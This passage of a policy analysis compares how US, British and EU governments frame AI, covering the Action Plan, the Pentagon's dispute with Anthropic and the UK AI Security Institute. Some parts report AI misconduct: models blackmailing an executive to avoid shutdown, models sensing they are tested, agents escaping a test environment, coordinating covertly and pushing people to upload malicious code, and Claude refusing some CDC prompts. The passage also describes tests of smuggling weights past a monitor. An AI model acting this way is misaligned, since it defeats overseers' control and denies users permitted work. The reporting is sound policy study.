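The infrastructure frame is strongest in the part of the Action Plan introduced by the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The plan argues that environmental permitting and other rules make it "almost impossible" to build data centres, chip factories and power plants fast enough. It recommends exempting more data-centre work from full environmental review and opening federal land to construction. It also recommends that agencies consider a nationwide permit under the Clean Water Act that would let builders start without giving notice first. Securitisation theory would predict exceptional measures of this kind, but property developers also ask for faster permits for reasons unrelated to national survival.

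Electricity is the next constraint. According to the plan, American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s, while China has quickly expanded its grid. The plan calls for keeping power plants from closing too early, getting more electricity through existing lines and connecting new sources, including nuclear and advanced geothermal plants. It also calls for bringing chip manufacturing back to the United States and removing "extraneous policy requirements" for subsidised factories.

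Treating AI as infrastructure also leads to safety measures, which mostly protect AI from outsiders. Builders are to keep adversaries' hardware and software out of data centres and out of the power and telecommunications systems that serve them. Data centres for the military and intelligence agencies must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". A data centre could meet all of these demanding standards and still run a model that ignores its operator's instructions.

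The claim that AI is a national asset can support both guarding model weights and giving them away. The Action Plan calls on defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their innovations from hackers and disloyal employees, whereas Biden had required developers to report their precautions. It also encourages open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because these could become global standards and so have "geostrategic value". The plan lets developers choose between open and closed release even for their best models, although a government could reasonably guard those and give away the rest.

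Biden, like Trump, took an interest in AI infrastructure. He signed an order on it six days before leaving office, and Trump revoked that order in July 2025, the same month his administration released the Action Plan.

The Genesis Mission order combines the infrastructure frame with the tool frame. It calls for using AI to speed up research in six fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. Tech Policy Press reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying it out. His department must combine its resources in what the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission* calls a "secure, unified platform". The order treats AI as a scientific instrument and the platform as a national facility that the government builds and protects.

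By March 2026 the administration was also addressing what this construction might cost households. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists faster data-centre construction alongside protection from higher energy rates. In the framework, the administration also asks Congress to ensure that security agencies have "sufficient technical capacity" to understand what frontier models can do, and that they plan for any concerns in consultation with developers. This would give the government more expertise but, unlike Biden's order, would not require the companies to report to it.

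### The AI Safety Institute under a new name

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute had started under Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. An executive order from Biden had told NIST to write guidelines for red-team tests and to start work on benchmarks for harmful AI abilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

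The new name drops the word "safety", but the Action Plan gave the centre many safety tasks the following month. CAISI was to publish guidance for agencies that evaluate AI systems, bring evaluators together at least twice a year, and join DARPA's research on interpretability and control. It was also to help write security standards for data centres and prepare incident-response teams for AI failures. A more political task was to test Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship".

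After the name change, the government continued to test models for dangerous abilities. In 2026 NIST identified a model from the Chinese company Zhipu as the most capable open-weight model so far in cyber operations, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026). Commerce's voluntary reviews have also covered leading American models.

The name may have helped the work survive, because an official who wanted to keep testing models in an administration hostile to "safety" had good reason to call it something else. But the change from compulsory to voluntary reporting was substantial. Biden's order required developers to give the government their red-team results, and without it the centre depends much more on developers' goodwill. The centre now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

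### The case for preemption

The administration's position on state AI laws hardened over eight months. In July 2025 the Action Plan proposed that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding, and limit that funding if the rules could make it less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. In December Trump signed an order specifically about state laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The March framework then called on Congress to preempt state AI laws it called "cumbersome", as Route Fifty's *White House releases regulatory vision for AI* (2026) reported. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* contrasts this direct request to Congress with earlier White House documents, which set out high-level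 strategy.

Trump's December order opens with a national-asset claim, that leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains". Its other arguments are more ordinary. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* reports the order's warning that a patchwork of state laws could burden companies with compliance work, affect interstate commerce and slow innovation. The order therefore calls for one "minimally burdensome" national framework.

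The complaint about a patchwork of state rules is partly reasonable however one thinks of AI. A company that sells the same chatbot in fifty states would rather follow one set of rules, just as a food company would rather print one label. Abiri's reply to the race argument, that good rules can save companies time, is less convincing when companies face fifty different sets of rules.

But this complaint supports any uniform rule, even one as strict as a compulsory federal licence. The administration also needs the race argument to justify a lenient rule.

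The practical effect would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. Crossan and colleagues describe the framework's preemption as "targeted", so some state laws would survive. They also note its warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. According to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), the framework would promote innovation without new regulatory bodies. If Congress followed this advice, a state's safety requirement could disappear without any federal equivalent.

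### Chinese models and the memory of Huawei

In November 2026, two Republican House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, applied the infrastructure frame to foreign AI. They had spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere built the main model in its coding product, Cursor, on a model from China's Moonshot AI. The food-delivery company DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models.

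In the House Select Committee on China's press release *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen fear that the same will happen with Chinese models and be harder to undo, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

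The companies' own answers only partly support the comparison. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer. A company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains, so Beijing would find it hard to cut that company off.

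The chairmen's claim that the models are hard to trace is better supported. The public learned what Cursor's model was built on only after an independent developer identified it. Chinese models also made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading open-model repository, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Dependence is the main danger in the report, but the chairmen also worry about how the models behave. They cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive topics. They also cite an assessment that Zhipu's newest model can build complete cyberattacks by itself. An estimated $4,400 would be enough to weaken its safeguards so that it refused only 3% to 6% of harmful requests, down from about 95%. But the chairmen attribute the models' behaviour to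 people. They write that a company that adopts a model brings in "the influence of those who developed and trained it". On this view, the danger comes from Beijing's intentions and from hackers who use the models, whereas an official with the agent frame would ask what a model might do against everyone's wishes.

The report's 12 recommendations match this diagnosis. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they include an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials" to show which models a product contains, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. The strictest measure would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny says the ban would also cover federal systems, with a narrow waiver process.

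Exclusion makes sense as a remedy for dependence and would also keep insecure code out of government systems, but it would do little to stop hackers. The chairmen mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. An American procurement rule would not have stopped that attacker, which is presumably why the chairmen also recommend sharing threat information and strengthening defences.

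The chairmen accuse Beijing of giving models away to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. The Action Plan sets a similar goal for the United States, to "ensure our allies are building on American technology". If a downloaded model gives its maker's country lasting influence, as both documents assume, American allies have the same reason to be cautious about American models. Whatever the security case for excluding cheap Chinese models, doing so would also benefit the American developers who compete with them.

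### Between the text and the policy

A signed strategy is good evidence of an administration's priorities and commitments. The recommendation that evaluators meet twice a year at CAISI, for example, is a commitment that anyone can check. But neither that recommendation nor Biden's 90-day deadline is evidence that the meetings took place or that companies filed reports. To find out, a researcher needs agency records, budgets and the companies' own accounts.

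Policymakers' private beliefs are even harder to determine. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the same introduction, which does not show who worried about unforeseen risks and who cared mainly about the AI race.

Some of the working policy is also secret. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, the White House withheld all 30 records it had found about its framework for reviewing models before release. One was a seven-page voluntary framework dated 31 July 2026.

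## Defence planning and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the American armed forces to become "AI-first". In his strategy for the Department of War (2026), he describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells his commanders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth does not say what he means by alignment. Among AI researchers, the word means getting a system to pursue the objectives people intend, so he may be asking soldiers to use systems that sometimes pursue something else. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, reads the sentence that way. But officials also use "alignment" to mean agreement among several offices on a plan. The preceding sentence is about cycle times and adoption rates, so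 he could just as well be complaining about slow coordination. The sentence alone is weak evidence of how Hegseth pictures AI.

### What the strategy speeds up

Hegseth tells the department to eliminate "blockers", which he expects to find in testing, certification and the security approvals required to run a system on a military network. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and Hegseth makes this a primary criterion for future purchases.

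The strategy also strengthens the Chief Digital and AI Office, which coordinates AI across the department. Anyone who refuses to give it data must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. Hegseth wants the office to measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use AI, what it contributes to missions and how "objective" the models are, but he does not ask for a count of accidents or failures.

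Tests that Congress has written into law are still required, and the board might use its waivers sparingly. Only the department's records could show how many tests it has skipped.

Hegseth mostly frames AI as a weapon. He wants it to make American troops "more lethal", and one of his projects aims to turn intelligence "into weapons in hours not years". Another develops AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). He treats these agents as equipment and does not discuss what a commander should do if one acts against orders. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's AI-acceleration strategy as the Pentagon's third in four years, so the wish for speed predates him.

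Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth also redefines "responsible AI". He rules out models with ideological "tuning" and models whose makers restrict lawful military uses. His officials have 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

### Why a military might need alignment

CNAS accepts that the United States has reason to hurry, but argues that alignment will itself become a military requirement. Until recently, armed forces kept AI away from important work mainly because it was not good enough. As models improve, lack of trust becomes the obstacle. Models are more useful for analysing intelligence when they have access to more data, and for planning operations when they are connected to command systems. A commander who cannot be sure what a model is trying to do has to withhold that access and loses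 much of the advantage.

The military already has experience with unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let through an Iraqi Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The Pentagon has since invested heavily in testing, which works reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules it follows. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, so engineers have no such rules to trace.

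According to CNAS, misalignment is also worse than ordinary unreliability in some respects. A targeting system that often misses gets safer as its aim improves, but one that has learned to aim at the wrong things gets more dangerous. Tests can also miss misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right. Conditions in war often differ from those in training, and an enemy will try to make them differ more.

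The Pentagon also cannot rely only on the alignment work that companies do for civilian customers, because developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while a military sometimes needs secrecy, deception and force. It needs a model that will deceive an enemy when a commander has authorised it but is always honest with the commander.

Much of CNAS's evidence comes from laboratory tests on models released in 2025, including scenarios in which models blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called these scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS acknowledges that models have behaved worse in experiments than in deployment. But it reports that on some tests Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. This makes a good test result less reassuring to a buyer.

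CNAS considers the danger greatest in models skilled at hacking or AI research, because they might copy themselves to an outside computer where their operators could not shut them down. An official who accepted this could give clerks chatbots within 30 days and still insist on months of testing for a model skilled at hacking. Hegseth does not make this distinction in his sentence. The agent frame is also compatible with wanting American military superiority, since CNAS treats alignment as one of the conditions for it.

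### Presidential memoranda and autonomous weapons

President Joe Biden had also wanted the military to adopt AI faster. His National Security Memorandum of October 2024 told defence and intelligence agencies to use AI more. An accompanying framework, which the Department of the Air Force describes as a guide to governance and risk management, set limits and banned some uses, including removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

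President Donald Trump replaced this approach on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*. The memorandum rescinds Biden's policy, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises its four pillars as adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under the accountability pillar, AI must not enable unauthorised surveillance, and commanders at every level are personally accountable for this.

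Trump also gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in 2023. It permits weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though many people believe it bans them. Their designs must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most new weapons of this kind.

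In the June memorandum, Trump asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A weapon could do that and still choose its own targets if a commander with the right authority had switched it on, so the phrase is compatible with either a stricter or a looser directive. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) suggests that the update could signal a major policy change.

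Other readers disagreed about the memorandum's safeguards. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC complained of "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to recruit technical talent.

In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress created an AI Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon to plan for much more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence, and for their risks. A separate Pentagon body removes obstacles to using today's AI.

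### From contract to blacklist

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the Anthropic dispute in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency cleared the company to support top-secret projects. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

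Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. The military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives the Pentagon's three million staff access to AI. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on Claude's use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two. From December to early March, the Pentagon's Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

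Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

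The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also barred any company that does business with the military from doing business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began cutting ties within days.

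Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that "we are very close here". Anthropic received notice of the designation that day. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had invoked two different procurement laws, as the company explained in a court brief (Anthropic, 2026).

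| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth invoked | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures while the case continued | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
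| Effect | Blocks Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon exclude Claude from its systems |
| Next step | The government appealed the March ruling in April | Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October |

In its April order, the D.C. Circuit (2026) weighed Anthropic's potential losses against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. It described the losses as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

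The government kept working with Anthropic in the meantime. Anthropic announced a powerful new model, Mythos, in April, and Amodei then discussed collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos.

In June, Trump extended the Pentagon's position to other AI companies in a memorandum. Crowell & Moring report that it orders the "termination for default or for convenience" of contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

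The Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish the move the following month.

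Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon argues first that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide, within the law, how the military fights. A contract that forbids a lawful use adds a restriction that Congress never passed. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

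The department also has a practical concern, which is that an officer who relies on a model in combat needs to know it will work. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company is free to criticise the government or decline its business, but creates operational uncertainty if it becomes a supplier and reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer is a fellow of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

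Michael made the security case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also said that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations. In a later declaration, he said the company's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call for permission, in real time, to make an exception to a red line. If his account is accurate, his worry is easy to understand, because having to call the company during a missile attack could delay the response.

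Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Government lawyers added that Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

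The D.C. Circuit's majority found this concern about reliability persuasive. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). His opinion held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

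### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons, as Amodei put it to Michael, was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He said the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and wrote that he was not second-guessing the department's operational expertise.

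On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawfulness is too weak a limit because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The company said that giving up its limits would betray the purpose for which its founders started it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

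Anthropic offered evidence against Michael's security case that it cannot see the military's prompts and cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it. A deployed model stays the same until the department replaces it. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before approving it for operations, and under the January strategy they now have about a month to do so.

The government did not rebut this evidence and conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that only the question of trust remained. She found that Trump and Hegseth had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising them, and that the law Hegseth used concerns sabotage by an adversary. She also stressed that the department is free to choose another vendor.

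The D.C. Circuit applied a different law and deferred far more to Hegseth. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the majority gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also says he skipped the notice the law requires.

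### What AI is, or who sets the limits

Most of the evidence suggests that the two sides were fighting over who may set limits. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable and, by the undisputed account of their meeting, never said that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The department accepts similar limits when the government writes them. Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons, and Trump's June memorandum prohibits unauthorised surveillance, though the government could authorise surveillance that Anthropic would refuse to support. According to the April order, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation.

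The timing also suggests that the government's description of Claude followed its decision. Before 2 March, the department had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic, even though the contract had always included the two restrictions and the model had not changed. Michael wrote in his own memorandum that the risk "escalated" during the negotiations, from a manageable business problem to an unacceptable threat. He may sincerely have lost trust in Anthropic, since officials can learn about a supplier by negotiating with it. But he learned about the company rather than its software, and the remedy was to remove the software.

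Hegseth's two threats are even harder to trace to a single view of AI. Using the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the supply-chain designation treated it as a danger. Either one would have punished Anthropic for its refusal. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report their safety tests to the government, whereas Hegseth threatened to use it to remove a developer's safety limits.

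Still, the two sides differed over what AI is, and CNAS attributes the confrontation partly to divergent views about reliability and alignment. If Claude is a tool like a rifle, its maker has little standing to tell the buyer how to use it. The developer's warning deserves more weight if Claude is a new kind of system with failures that only its developer understands well. This difference explains Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons better than its position on surveillance, because perfect reliability would make Claude more useful for mass surveillance and Anthropic would presumably still refuse to allow that use.

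At the May hearing, Katsas called the model "unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic would largely agree, but it took this unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons, while the judges took it as a reason to let the Pentagon drop Claude. Replacing Claude helps only if the supplier is the problem, because the models that replace it are black boxes too.

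Each side also had interests at stake. Anthropic markets itself as the careful AI company, and giving up its red lines would have damaged that reputation. But it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which would be a lot to lose for the sake of marketing. The Pentagon wanted a precedent that would hold for every other supplier.

### What Congress took up

Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them. A limit that covers every supplier has to come from the Pentagon, the president or Congress. Senators Elissa Slotkin and Kirsten Gillibrand have each proposed legislation on military AI, as have Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs.

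In July 2026 a Senate committee approved language that would bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The Pentagon had already operated under a similar ban in Biden's framework, so putting the limit into law was relatively easy to accept. The measure covers neither of the uses that Anthropic refused to support.

*Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill before Congress that month would bar the Pentagon from designating an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms. The bill would protect a company that refuses to let the military use its model for mass surveillance, but the military could still buy a model for that purpose from another company.

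## Strategy documents in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

The British government, the European Commission and China's State Council have all described AI as a source of power and said they must build it or lead in it, but they regulate it differently. China makes companies register many chatbots before the public can use them, the European Union has passed a broad AI law, and Britain, like the United States, relies mostly on developers' cooperation. These differences suggest that seeing AI as a national asset is not enough to explain why American officials resist compulsory safety rules.

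### Britain as an AI maker

In January 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had commissioned from the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Clifford argued that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". He wanted it to have "national champions", British companies at the frontier of AI, and thought they might be critical to national security by 2030. He also wanted the state to control some computing power so that it could keep critical services running if the market didn't supply enough.

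Clifford's case for owning AI was partly about safety. He expected the people and countries that decide how AI systems operate, including how safe they are, to have great influence over everyone else's lives. A country without a frontier company would have little say. President Joe Biden had also linked leadership to safeguards, but he could impose duties on companies in his own country. Clifford advised Britain to be the best state partner to the companies building frontier AI, which gives a government a reason not to annoy them.

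Clifford recommended keeping Britain's "pro-innovation approach" and making every regulator publish an annual account of how it had helped AI grow. If regulators remained too cautious, the government could consider creating a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which would issue pilot licences that override a sector's rules and would take on the liability. Such a licence would free a company from existing rules, the opposite of the licensing that some safety advocates want.

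He also wanted the government to keep expanding the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models, and to set out quickly how it would regulate them. But he said any regulation should preserve the trust and collaboration that the institute had built.

The infrastructure frame is also strong in Britain. In September 2024 the government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, a UK government publication, says the designation lets the government support the industry during a critical incident. The ministerial statement, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure* (2024), applied the term "data infrastructure" to cloud services as well as the buildings. Like the American security standards for data centres, the designation protects only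 against outside threats.

Clifford proposed "AI Growth Zones" where developers could get planning approval and electricity faster. A year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report listed five zones. It also listed £2 billion to expand computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and up to £500 million to back British AI companies.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

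On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

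Kyle said the institute's work would not change. In a statement to the UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he added that the new name reflected the priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. This understates the change, because the institute's stated goal at its launch in 2023 was, as eWeek pointed out, to explore "all the risks", including social harms. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* interpreted the new partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

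Research on loss of control continued, however. In the same statement on national security, Kyle used the agent frame, telling Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

The institute's research agenda, which techUK (2025) dates to 6 May of that year, shows what this meant in practice. AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk:

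- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, such as biology that could also help someone make a weapon
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation and deception by AI.

The autonomous systems team studies whether models can get around the measures meant to control them, and whether they tend to try. It built 50 tasks to measure the abilities a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test, researchers give a model a legitimate job and check whether it can also smuggle out a model's weights without a second AI system detecting it.

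The AI Security Institute's alignment team was blunter in a post about its plans, saying that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence. The institute also started a fund for outside research. *Our priority research areas* lists the fund's goals, which include designing systems that do not attempt dangerous actions.

Britain continued its work on dangerous abilities after the name change, as the United States did after its own a few months later. Britain gave up research on bias and free speech, the part that the Trump administration most disliked. Counting the words "safety" and "security" in official documents would therefore wrongly suggest that Britain had lost interest in misaligned AI.

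### Runaway agents and a cybersecurity bill

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at several organisations acted in ways their operators had not intended. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, described the incidents to Parliament in September in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). One agent had used an unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for days through an unintended channel. Some had tried to get people to upload malicious code. After an incident of its own, the AI Security Institute stopped the work and published its investigation.

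Narayan told Parliament that how each agent went about its task "was decided by the agent alone". But he added that all of the incidents happened during testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that some of the test environments were badly configured. He said existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. An official could accept every fact in his statement and still conclude that the problem was poor security.

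The measures that followed mostly fit this second explanation. Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers services such as hospitals and utilities, to address loss of control. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government would also look at how to get companies to report near misses.

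Narayan also told AI developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", but he had no specific power to enforce this. The following month, *Guardrails for growth* (House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) pointed out that Britain had no law on the safety of frontier AI and identified ten gaps. The government could not compel developers to provide a model for testing, report incidents or halt a release. Safeguards for irreversible releases were also inadequate. The institute depends on developers' goodwill, which does not guarantee that a company will act when its own safety assessment differs from the government's.

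British ministers therefore came to describe AI as an agent before they had the powers that this description seems to require. One explanation is lack of time, since only ten weeks passed between Narayan's statement and the committee's report. The committee gave another explanation, that companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Officials also already had a cybersecurity bill under way, and adding AI agents to it was easier than starting again. This supports Guo and Zhang's view that institutional habits help determine how governments respond to a threat.

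The MPs on the committee were freer than ministers to recommend tough powers because they did not have to negotiate access with the developers. In distinguishing frontier AI from conventional tools, they stressed that it can serve many purposes. Someone can hold that view and demand new powers without believing that AI has goals.

### A European product law and European gigafactories

The European Union relied on the AI Act of 2024, the product-safety law that Boine described, rather than on goodwill or cybersecurity law. The Act bans a few uses, including social scoring. Before selling a system for a "high-risk" use such as hiring, its provider must assess the risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act mostly reflects the tool frame, since these duties depend on what people use the system for. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national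 security purposes, so the weapon frame hardly arises.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties that apply regardless of what their customers do. They must test their models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help them comply. Signatories to the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including loss of control. The European Union thus added an agent-frame risk to its product regulation without first describing AI in general as an agent.

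The Commission also wants Europe to own AI. In its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, it proposed up to five "gigafactories" (computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each) and €20 billion to encourage investment in them. It aimed to at least triple the European Union's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission also offered to help companies comply with the AI Act, and did not propose to repeal it.

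But in November 2025, in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus, the Commission did propose delaying the rules for high-risk systems. Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal, they would apply once technical standards and other guidance were ready. The latest dates would be December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to fix those two dates and drop the link to the standards.

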